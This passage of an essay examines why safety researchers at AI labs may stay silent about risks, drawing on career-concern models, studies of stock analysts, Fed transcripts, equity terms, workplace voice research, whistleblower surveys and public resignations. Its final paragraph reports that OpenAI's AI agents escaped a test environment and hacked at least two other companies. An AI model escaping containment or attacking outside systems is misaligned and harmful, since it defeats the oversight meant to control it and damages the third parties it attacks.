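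An honest researcher who expects a more dangerous model next year therefore has a reason to say nothing this year. If every honest researcher reasons this way, only alarmists will warn of danger, and leaders will stop listening to warnings. Morris proves that this complete loss of information is guaranteed only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones. This result is less reassuring at a frontier lab than in most workplaces, where people would still speak up about the most important decisions. A researcher at a frontier lab who expects each model to be more dangerous than the last will always think that the next decision matters more.

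Morris's result also depends on some assumptions that a lab can influence. Morris assumes that the adviser can't prove afterwards what she saw. A researcher with recorded test runs can, although her overall judgment of the risk remains hard to prove. Morris also assumes that leaders worry about bias in only one direction. If they are equally suspicious of people who call every AI model safe, honest advisers can tell the truth in the simplest version of Morris's model. But ignoring reputations altogether would have a drawback, because fear of being labelled alarmist restrains real alarmists, and an adviser's record helps leaders recognise them.

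### Stock analysts and the rewards for optimism

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and anyone can check their accuracy within months. That should make accuracy easier to reward than it is in AI safety. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, used data on 12,336 analysts at 619 US brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 to study what helped their careers.

They counted a move to one of the ten or so most prestigious houses as a step up and a move away from one as a step down. They scored the accuracy of analysts with at least three years' experience against others who covered the same companies. They scored optimism by how often an analyst's forecasts were above the other analysts' average. Their comparisons accounted for experience, employer, year and the number of companies covered, and the results for optimism also accounted for accuracy.

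| Group of analysts | Moving up (average 2.73% a year) | Moving down (average 7.77% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate tenth | 41% more likely | No clear effect |
| Least accurate tenth | 52% less likely | 62% more likely |
| Most optimistic tenth | 90% more likely | 38% less likely |
| Least optimistic tenth | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Accuracy helped, but optimism did more to help people move up. Pessimists suffered no clear penalty. If the same holds in a safety team, warnings could become rarer without anyone being punished for giving them, because promotions would go to the people who reassure.

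The closest parallel to a researcher at a lab is an analyst covering a company that the analyst's own employer had recently taken public for a fee. Among analysts who covered more of these stocks, poor accuracy did less damage to their careers and optimism gave more protection against moving down. Poor accuracy also mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s than before it.

Hong and Kubik couldn't observe pay, and optimistic analysts may have had other qualities that employers valued. Brokerage houses also had an unusually direct reason to like optimism, since it generated trading commissions. A lab gains from a reassuring risk report too, because it can release the model sooner, but nobody has published similar data on safety researchers' careers.

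### What publishing transcripts did to junior central bankers

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Most members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that typed transcripts had survived, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The same people therefore debated first in what they thought was private, and later knowing that their words would be published.

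Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, for the 19 members serving at the time. If career concerns influenced members, newer ones should have reacted more than those with long records, so the researchers estimated how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve.

Each meeting included a round on the state of the economy, for which members prepared in advance, and a round on policy, in which they responded to a proposal from the chairman, Alan Greenspan. In the policy round, newcomers asked 52% fewer questions and made 34% fewer statements, relative to the veterans. They also kept to a narrower range of topics and used less language that usually goes with dissent. The evidence on dissent is weaker than the rest, because it comes from a statistical model of the members' wording, and the researchers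 found no significant difference when they used an earlier study's hand-coded record of dissents.

But publication also made newcomers prepare better. In the round on the economy, they cited 48% more numbers than before, relative to the veterans, and covered a wider range of topics. Other members also became more likely to take up the newcomers' topics afterwards. The newcomers' influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

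That conclusion depends on measuring which topics people discussed, and such a measure can't show whether a withheld objection would have changed a decision. The committee's members were also senior officials thinking about outsiders who would read their words years later, whereas a junior researcher may be speaking in front of the person who rates her. A lab that starts recording its launch meetings should still expect a similar effect, with junior staff arriving better prepared and saying less once a leader has proposed a decision.

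### What she could lose in money

AI labs pay their staff partly in shares or similar units. These usually vest over several years, meaning the employee gradually gains the right to keep them. If she resigns or the lab dismisses her, she normally loses whatever hasn't vested.

Even vested shares in a private company can be hard to sell. The company usually has to approve a sale, and it often decides when staff can sell and who can take part. A researcher may therefore hold shares worth millions and still depend on the company's goodwill to sell them, even after she leaves.

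OpenAI's old exit terms show how a company could use equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. They also risked exclusion from future share sales. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Within days the company said it would not cancel vested equity, dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. While those terms applied, a researcher who criticised OpenAI after leaving might have lost money she had already earned.

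When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, about 5,300 employees reportedly held shares worth a combined $232 billion (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though early employees probably hold far more and recent hires far less.

Anthropic employees couldn't sell all their shares at once. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported a plan to let existing holders sell some shares in the offering, with longer lock-ups than usual (periods after a listing when insiders can't sell). After the listing, insiders still had billions of shares locked up, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The share price had opened at $111.50 and was down to $88.30 by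 that Friday. The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reported that shares in Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs.

Once the lock-ups end, an Anthropic researcher with vested shares should be able to sell them on the open market without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. She can then afford to lose her job, which makes it easier to object. A recent hire whose shares are mostly unvested gains much less from the listing. Employees can also now see what their shares are worth each day, so a researcher who wants to delay a launch may feel that she is costing her colleagues money.

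Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares. The chance that the lab dismisses her before they vest is 2% if she drops her objection and 10% if she presses it. Pressing it therefore costs her 8% of $3 million, or $240,000, in expectation. These probabilities are invented, and no lab has published actual figures.

The cost is lower if she can easily find another job, falling to $80,000 if the new employer would replace two thirds of the lost shares. If the objection could also lower her rating, an extra 25% chance of a rating that costs her $200,000 in bonus and new shares would add $50,000.

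The expected cost also matters more to some people than to others. A researcher who already has $20 million in shares she can sell may not change her behaviour over $240,000. Someone with a mortgage and few savings may care much more about the one-in-ten chance of losing everything that hasn't vested.

### Why some researchers may gain by disagreeing

Safety researchers are scarce, and several rich companies want to hire them. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly criticised its approach to safety, he had a new job at Anthropic within two weeks. A lab that dismisses a respected researcher for an objection may lose her to a competitor and find it harder to recruit others. Its leaders know this, so her real chance of dismissal may be far below 10%.

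Outside the lab, other safety researchers, charitable funders, journalists and government institutes may admire a researcher who stood up to her employer. If she hopes to work for one of them next, an objection could help her career even if it annoys her manager.

Morris's argument can also work in reverse. Suppose outsiders think 20% of a lab's researchers call every model safe, while the rest do so only when it's true. If the outsiders think one model in ten is dangerous, a reassuring report raises the chance that its author calls every model safe from 20% to only 22%. If they think nine in ten are dangerous, it rises to 71%, and a warning would prove that she doesn't. With that second audience, an honest researcher has a reason to withhold a true reassurance. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show more generally that unbiased experts sometimes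 take the unpopular position because it helps their reputations.

Whether researchers conform also depends on how well they know their own ability. Hansen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which experts who don't know how good they are conform, while those who do know, whether good or bad, may exaggerate to look confident. Even someone who knows her evidence is poor can gain by taking an unexpected position, because it makes her look clever. An exaggerated warning about a rare catastrophe is also fairly safe for the person who makes it, since years without a disaster won't prove it wrong.

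A lab's leaders can't assume that researchers always understate their warnings. One researcher may soften her findings for her manager while a teammate exaggerates his for outside readers, and both may believe they are being careful.

A strong job market protects a researcher's income better than it protects her influence. A lab can keep her on full pay but stop inviting her to launch meetings. If she moves to a competitor, the first lab still releases the model, without her there to object. The companies most likely to hire her build similar models under similar commercial pressure, so their managers may not want someone with a reputation for delaying launches.

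The hope of being hired elsewhere can also bias a researcher's judgment. Horton, Serafeim and Wu found in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* that analysts' first forecasts of the year were more optimistic for banks that might hire them, and their last ones more pessimistic, which made them easier for the banks to beat. The analysts didn't do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them, and analysts with more biased forecasts seem to have benefited. A safety researcher who hopes to join a rival lab might likewise be less critical of that lab's models, or of practices that all the labs share.

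### Who has the least protection

The evidence on career risk is strongest for junior staff. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. The transcript study is consistent with this, as is Holmström's model, in which one result counts for much more when employers know little else about a person. Junior researchers at a lab also tend to have fewer vested shares to live on. If their work is confidential, they have little to show another employer except a reference from the manager they disagreed with.

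In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Finding a sponsor in that time might be easy for a well-known researcher but harder for someone two years out of a doctorate. The deadline seems likely to discourage visa holders from objecting, but no published study appears to have tested this at AI labs.

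People in non-technical roles, such as policy, communications and operations, benefit least from the shortage of safety researchers. More people can do their jobs, and rival labs have less reason to compete for them. They may still be the first to notice certain problems, such as a public statement that describes a risk more mildly than the internal report. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often they raise such concerns or what happens to them when they do.

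## What workplace studies show about speaking up

Psychologists and management researchers have studied for decades how often people keep quiet about concerns at work, and whether managers rate them lower for speaking up. They have mostly studied restaurant staff, hospital staff, office workers and students. Very few have studied AI labs, so most of the findings apply to safety researchers only by inference.

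### What people keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four remembered feeling unable, at least once, to raise something important with their bosses. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up where they worked. Some could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, and they could usually discuss a particular task but not a wider problem with the organisation.

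Interviewees most often avoided raising the competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. This was followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35%), disagreement with company decisions or a boss's position (22.5%), and ethical or fairness issues (20%). A researcher who thinks her manager has signed a mistaken risk report has a concern that fits most of these categories.

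The interviewees could give more than one reason for staying quiet:

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own inexperience, short service or low rank | 32.5% |
| Others might see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| A structure or culture closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| It could damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would change nothing | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
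| It could hurt or embarrass someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

Fewer than a quarter of these people mentioned a fear of retaliation, which puts it quite far down the list. A lab's promise not to retaliate addresses that fear but won't help someone who thinks speaking up is pointless.

Milliken and her colleagues also suggest how a bad label could eventually lower a person's performance. Colleagues trust a "troublemaker" less and leave her out of discussions, so she struggles to get information and cooperation and gets less done. If this happened to a safety researcher, her manager could honestly record in January that her work had got worse, without noticing that the decline began with her objection in October.

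Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 indicated that colleagues also knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it. If a safety team works the same way, five people's silence about a draft report isn't five independent signs that the report is sound.

The study is better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how many do. The percentages are rough, since each interviewee accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The interviewees were also part-time MBA students at one university who volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, so people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to take part.

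Some of this caution may come from beliefs that people have never tested. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees held back even suggestions that would have helped the company. Surveys then showed that five beliefs were common and helped to explain silence:

- Criticising a practice will offend the person who created it.
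- A person needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages a career.

Any of these beliefs could be true of a particular manager, but someone who always acts on them will never find out. The belief about needing solid data seems especially harmful in safety work. A researcher who gets worrying results late might repeat the tests before telling anyone, and by the time she finishes, the lab may have released the model.

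People don't necessarily experience these beliefs as fear. Ragan's trade-press article *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that speaking up can simply feel out of place. A researcher who feels that way may sincerely say in a survey that she isn't afraid of her manager.

### What a single ally changes

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines matched another in length. People working alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. But Asch put each student in a group of people who were secretly working for him, and on 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The 123 students went along with the group in about 37% of those judgments, though around a quarter of them never did.

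Asch then gave the student one partner who answered correctly, and errors fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Students made errors only 9% of the time even when the partner disagreed with the group by choosing an answer that was further off than the group's. They seem to have resisted the group because it was no longer unanimous.

Asch also found that the student's errors rose abruptly when the partner switched to the majority halfway through, but rose less when the partner left the room with an excuse about an appointment. A safety team might see something similar when a colleague who shared a doubt withdraws it just before the launch meeting, though nobody appears to have studied this in a lab.

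Franzen and Mader (2023) replicated the basic result in Switzerland with 210 participants. They found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers.

Nobody in Asch's groups had power over anyone else, and the students could see the right answer. A launch meeting has a hierarchy and an uncertain question, both of which probably make it harder to disagree. But researchers also have weeks to examine their data and can talk to colleagues beforehand, which Asch's students couldn't do. One cheap precaution is for a researcher to find out before the meeting whether anyone shares her doubt. (Whether a colleague whom the lab has assigned to object would help as much is a separate question.)

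### Does speaking up lower a rating?

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) provides the most direct test. It distinguishes speaking up to change an accepted policy or practice ("challenging voice") from speaking up to defend one ("supportive voice"). The Institute for Public Relations has published a summary of the paper's three studies.

The first used data on 281 restaurants from store managers and their supervisors. People who used challenging voice tended to receive poor performance ratings, while those who used supportive voice received better ones. This is only a correlation. Weaker performers may complain more, or they may run restaurants with more to complain about.

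In the second study, Burris avoided that problem by controlling what the raters saw. He gave 45 MBA students and working professionals written material about an employee who spoke up in one of the two ways, and asked them to respond as the employee's manager. They rated the challenger as a worse performer, less loyal and more threatening, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates ran the supply strategy of an imaginary bookshop chain. Members who challenged their leader again tended to get lower ratings and less backing for their suggestions.

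Burris's experiments compare someone who challenges a policy with someone who defends it, but a worried researcher usually has to choose between challenging and saying nothing. The experiments don't show whether challengers do worse than employees who stay silent. The samples are also small, and the raters in the experiments had no history with the people they rated. Still, the results of all three studies agree, and perceptions of disloyalty and threat help to explain them. Leaders who feel threatened by an employee's challenge also tend to empower that employee less, according to a more recent study described by NC State (2025). At a lab, that could mean leaving the researcher out of the next launch review while her rating stays the same.

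Challenging voice is broader than warning, because a proposal for a new test can also challenge accepted practice. The evidence on warnings comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, by Chamberlin, Newton and LePine, which pools earlier studies. In those studies, promotive voice (suggesting improvements) was associated with higher job performance, and prohibitive voice (warning of harm) with lower. People who warn of harm therefore tend to look like worse performers than people who suggest improvements.

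This finding comes closest to the position of a safety researcher, but it doesn't prove that warnings cause low ratings. People who are already unhappy or struggling may notice more problems. Somebody on a failing project has more to warn about and also fewer accomplishments that year. A safety researcher also differs from nearly everyone in this literature because finding problems is her job. A restaurant manager might see a warning as a distraction from serving food, whereas a safety manager has at least a formal reason to value it. That could shrink the penalty, though the head of product might still hold the warning against her.

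Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001) followed 180 employees over two years and found that those who spoke up more made slower progress in pay and promotion, while those who scored highly on innovation progressed faster. The study's measure of speaking up didn't separate warnings from suggestions, so it can't show which kind held people back.

There is also good evidence that managers reward people for speaking up. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard* (2013), Burris, Detert and Romney studied 7,578 employees and their 335 general managers at a national restaurant chain. They asked both groups how much each employee spoke up, and compared the answers with performance ratings and dismissals. Employees did well when they and their managers agreed that they spoke up a lot. Employees had worse outcomes if they reported speaking up more than their managers said they did, and better outcomes if they reported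 speaking up less.

The sample is far larger than those in Burris's experiments, and the outcomes include which employees lost their jobs. But managers judged both how much an employee spoke up and how well she performed. A manager who likes an employee may rate her highly and also remember her as full of useful ideas. The study was also about speaking up to improve things, so it doesn't show what happened to people who asked their managers to stop something.

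The gap between the two views may matter in a lab. A researcher who adds two careful sentences to an appendix may believe she has objected to a launch, while her manager remembers only that she was late with her section. She then gets no credit for objecting, but still has to deal with any friction it caused.

The evidence supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Managers often reward suggestions that they recognise as helpful, and they tend to think less of people who challenge them. Warnings go with lower performance, for reasons that remain partly unclear. Nobody has measured the size of any penalty in a frontier lab, and it may be close to zero under some managers. (Pessimistic stock analysts, for what it's worth, suffered no clear penalty.)

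### Why a warning is less welcome than a suggestion

A researcher who tested the model on industrial control systems might write, "For the next model, we should allow four weeks for this test." Her manager can agree, put it in next year's plan and take some credit for it. If she writes, "The rating in this report is wrong and we shouldn't release on the 14th," the manager has to deal with it immediately.

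The warning also implies that somebody made a mistake, and the manager signed the report. Acting on it would definitely cause a delay, while the benefit might never be visible to anyone. The warning often comes without a solution, because she may know that the model helps novices but not how to prevent it.

A good relationship with a manager may not do much to help employees speak up or managers listen. MacMillan (2020) studied both sides of these conversations, and predicted that employees with strong relationships would warn their leaders more and that the leaders would be more receptive. "Neither was true," co-author Charlice Hurst told Notre Dame. Perhaps employees who get on well with their manager fear losing a friendship, and managers may feel betrayed by a friend's warning. A lab therefore shouldn't assume that warm relations within a team will lead people to give warnings.

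A common piece of advice is to turn a warning into a proposal, such as a plan to release two weeks later with a better filter. Whiting, Maynes and colleagues (2012) varied several features of how an employee spoke up, including whether she offered a solution and when she spoke, and found that the message, the speaker and the setting could all affect how people rated her. The advice is sensible when such a plan exists, but if managers only welcome problems that come with solutions, they will hear least about the dangers nobody knows how to fix.

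### How much depends on the manager

Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking a basic question or telling the boss that a plan won't work. In 1999, she measured it with a short survey of 51 teams at one manufacturing company. The survey asked, for instance, whether the team held mistakes against people and whether members could bring up tough issues. Teams that scored higher did more to learn from their errors and performed better as a result.

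Psychological safety doesn't require people to be nice to each other or to agree. A team can be pleasant because everyone avoids the one subject that would cause an argument.

*Psychological Safety*, a meta-analysis, draws on 136 samples with over 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. Studies generally find that psychological safety is higher where people have good relations with their leaders, and that people learn more and share more information where it is high. Most of the evidence is correlational, so a team may feel safe because it is doing well. Surveys that ask the same person about both safety and behaviour also tend to overstate the connection.

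Factors that encourage employees to make suggestions do not necessarily encourage warnings equally. A meta-analysis by Chamberlin, Newton and LePine found that over a third of the factors it examined had significantly different relationships with suggestions and warnings. According to its abstract, these include psychological safety and a leader's openness. In the study of Chinese employees that established the distinction, Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) found that psychological safety best predicted later warnings, while a sense of duty to improve things best predicted later suggestions. If that holds for safety researchers, who usually have a strong sense of duty already, making objections safer will encourage warnings more than strengthening that sense of duty.

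Immediate managers strongly influence whether people speak up. Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain and found that people spoke up more to managers who seemed open to hearing them, largely because they felt safer. The effect was strongest among the best performers. In a lab, a manager's openness may therefore have the most effect on whether the people with the best evidence speak up.

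A manager's openness can also partly make up for low status. Morrison, See and Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. People who felt powerless spoke up less, but the effect was much smaller when they saw their supervisor as open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. For a junior researcher on a temporary visa, a manager's openness might matter more than any policy in the staff handbook.

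One manager's influence is limited, though. A researcher may feel safe with her team lead and still worry about the product director who will attend the calibration meeting. A psychological safety survey with questions only about "this team" would miss that worry. And because the effect depends so much on one person, a reorganisation can quickly remove it.

### Evidence from technology companies and AI labs

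Two interview-based studies cover work closer to a safety researcher's. For *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software workers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 people. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether a whole industry should exist, and many were about military uses, surveillance or privacy. People could usually recognise a problem but often lacked the power to act on it, because they couldn't afford to lose the job or because the organisation's incentives worked against it. This was true even of engineers whose skills gave them more bargaining power than most workers have.

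For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their work was hard to express in the metrics their companies used to judge success, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. As a result, raising an ethical issue became a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised backgrounds. Safety researchers at frontier labs often have higher status and a clearer mandate, but they face the same launches, metrics and reorganisations.

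Direct evidence from the labs is thin. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit in Berlin that supports insiders with concerns, ran an anonymous survey of lab staff in 2025. Its founder, Karl Koch, described early results in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

- 55% worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but didn't know that it existed.
- Roughly half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
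- Over 90% didn't know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None was confident that the government would understand a concern or act on it.

Koch didn't say how many people had answered, and the survey was still running. The Initiative campaigns for stronger protection and had sent the survey out partly through its own network, so worried employees may have been more likely to respond. The questions also dealt largely with formal reporting, and someone who has never heard of the whistleblowing policy may still argue with her manager every week.

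The written answers reveal more about everyday silence. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that one employee expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that another found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. At least one former insider told AIWI that a manager would automatically learn if an employee took the training on how to report a concern. These are individual accounts from people AIWI couldn't name, but they resemble what Milliken's interviewees described two decades earlier.

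In 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University designed a better survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks which concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Every question is optional, including the one about who employs them. To filter out impostors, AIWI uses targeted recruitment and factual questions that only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

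Some employees do speak up. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026. Anonymous disclosures have also become common. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* counts 16 cases about AI safety among the 30 that it selected between March 2025 and February 2026. But signing a letter with a thousand others is much easier than objecting alone to a manager's report, and people who disclose anonymously may not have felt able to speak under their own names.

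### How to measure silence in a team

A lab can learn more about silence among its staff by comparing what people say anonymously with what is in the official documents. Counting objections can't measure silence, because silence looks like agreement.

Before a draft risk report circulates, the lab asks everyone who worked on the tests to estimate the same specific risk anonymously, such as the chance that the model will help a novice disrupt an industrial control system within a year of release. It asks them again after the manager signs the report. The report has to use the same scale as the estimates, because readers can't compare 4% with "low" unless the lab has defined "low".

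Suppose the lab defines "low" as under 2%, the report gives a rating of "low", and nine researchers anonymously answer 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 15%. The median is 4%, twice the limit, and five of the nine answers are above the limit. The lab should then ask each researcher whether she told anybody who could have changed the report. If all five did, the manager overruled them, and the leaders can ask why. If none did, the team has a problem with people staying silent.

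A gap doesn't prove that the report is wrong. The manager may know about a safeguard that the researchers haven't seen. Somebody may also exaggerate, since an anonymous estimate of 15% carries no penalty. If everyone missed a danger, all nine estimates will be low and the method won't reveal it. In a team of nine, colleagues may also easily guess who wrote 15%. An outside party could collect the answers and pass on only the median and the range for larger groups.

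The wording of a survey question greatly affects how many people appear to withhold concerns. In Milliken's study, about half of the people said they were generally comfortable speaking up, but only 15% said they had never felt unable to. So at least a third of the sample were generally comfortable speaking up and had still kept something important to themselves. A staff survey that asks "Do you feel able to speak up?" would count all of them as able to.

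A more useful question is about a specific event: "In the past six months, did you have a concern about a model's risks that you didn't raise with anyone who could act on it?" Researchers can then ask what kind of concern it was, why the person didn't raise it and whether colleagues knew. The survey will still miss people who softened a sentence without seeing that as withholding anything, and people who don't believe the survey is anonymous.

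A technique that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, called randomised response, can help with distrust. In one version, each person privately rolls a die. She answers "yes" if it shows 1 and "no" if it shows 6, whatever the truth, and answers honestly otherwise. A "yes" therefore reveals little about any individual, but the lab can work out the share of people who withheld a concern. If a fraction q of the answers are "yes", then

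share who withheld a concern = (q − 1/6) / (2/3)

If 24 of 60 researchers answer "yes", q is 0.40 and the estimated share is 35%. The 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, compared with 12 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With a dozen people the margin is over 40 points, so the technique is only useful for a group as large as a whole department.

Labs can track how many concerns people raise, how many the lab resolves, how often people raise them anonymously, and how many of those who spoke up later left. AIWI recommends measures like these and points out that a low number of reports isn't necessarily good. In an early study, Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units and expected to find fewer where the teams worked well together. The better-led units recorded more, apparently because the nurses there were more willing to report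 them. Similarly, if recorded objections double after a lab appoints a more approachable head of safety, its leaders could easily mistake the increase for a sign that problems have grown.

Records and staff surveys leave out former employees, who may have had the most to say. A lab can ask former researchers the same question about withheld concerns six months after they leave, through someone who has no influence over their references or shares.

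## What staff letters and resignations can show

Some researchers publicly explain why they left a lab, and some who stay sign open letters. Outsiders have little other evidence of how a lab treats internal objections. For each case, it helps to know what the person claimed, whether they had already raised it inside the company and how the company replied.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people, until May 2024. When he left, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The American Bazaar reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time". They therefore already knew his view.

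Leike also made a complaint that others could check, that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune soon reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to that share. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike was about to join a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but he also spoke while OpenAI's old exit terms could still threaten a critic's vested equity.

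In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "Right to Warn". They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. The Hill reported that they asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that they also wanted protection from retaliation. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline.

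The letter is weak evidence about any launch decision because the signers made no claim about a particular model. It is better evidence about how safe people felt speaking openly, since six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left that October, partly because of the company's limits on publishing. Brundage also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for such systems, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. The company said it supported Brundage's decision to do policy research elsewhere. The complaint about publishing is more informative than the one about readiness, because Brundage had helped write the publishing rules and knew how the company applied them.

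The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he said in an internal message that he was frustrated that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. Wired reported that he saw a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was releasing the technology itself. Kwon was defending a policy more than denying it. Comparing the studies Cunningham's team started against those OpenAI published could test his claim, but only OpenAI has the full list.

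### Three departures in the first half of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a team in Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and bioterrorism, and that he wanted to write and study poetry. Global News quotes him as writing that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", the statement most relevant to Anthropic. He named no decision where this happened, so nobody can confirm or refute the claim.

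News reports also exaggerated his position. Il Sole 24 Ore later called him Anthropic's head of security. Anthropic thanked him for his research but told CNN that he hadn't been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

Zoë Hitzig, another economist, left OpenAI the same week, on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give OpenAI a growing incentive to exploit what they had shared. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's stated rules but worried that later ones would not. OpenAI said that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers wouldn't see users' conversations. Those promises don't address her concern that the company will eventually weaken them. There seems to be no public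 account of whether she had raised the issue internally.

She and Cunningham co-wrote a 2025 OpenAI paper on how people use ChatGPT. Their departures are therefore not two independent signs of trouble across the company, though both knew its economic research well.

Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind has the most detailed public record of an employee raising objections internally. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign against Google's work with US immigration enforcement. The campaign became an attempt to stop the company from giving the Pentagon its AI without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

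- In February he emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud about immigration enforcement. None of them replied.
- On 26 February he posted his objections to a Pentagon deal in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues marked their support. About 250 then signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.
- In March senior managers told him that Google wouldn't accept a deal allowing "all lawful use". He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would.
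- On 1 April he sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight rules. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Members of their teams said he wouldn't hear back for months.
- On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed.

The New York Times had reported the petition, and the deal went the way he had predicted. He easily got a message to the person in charge but never got an evaluation of his proposal. A lab that measured only whether staff can contact its leaders could count his case as a success.

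Turner tells readers that they can't verify his accounts of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. He also includes evidence that favours Google, such as a Bloomberg report that the company withdrew from a $100 million drone contest after an internal ethics review. Google doesn't appear to have answered the essay publicly. Turner was objecting to a contract, so his experience may not be typical of researchers who dispute a risk assessment or test result.

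### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026).

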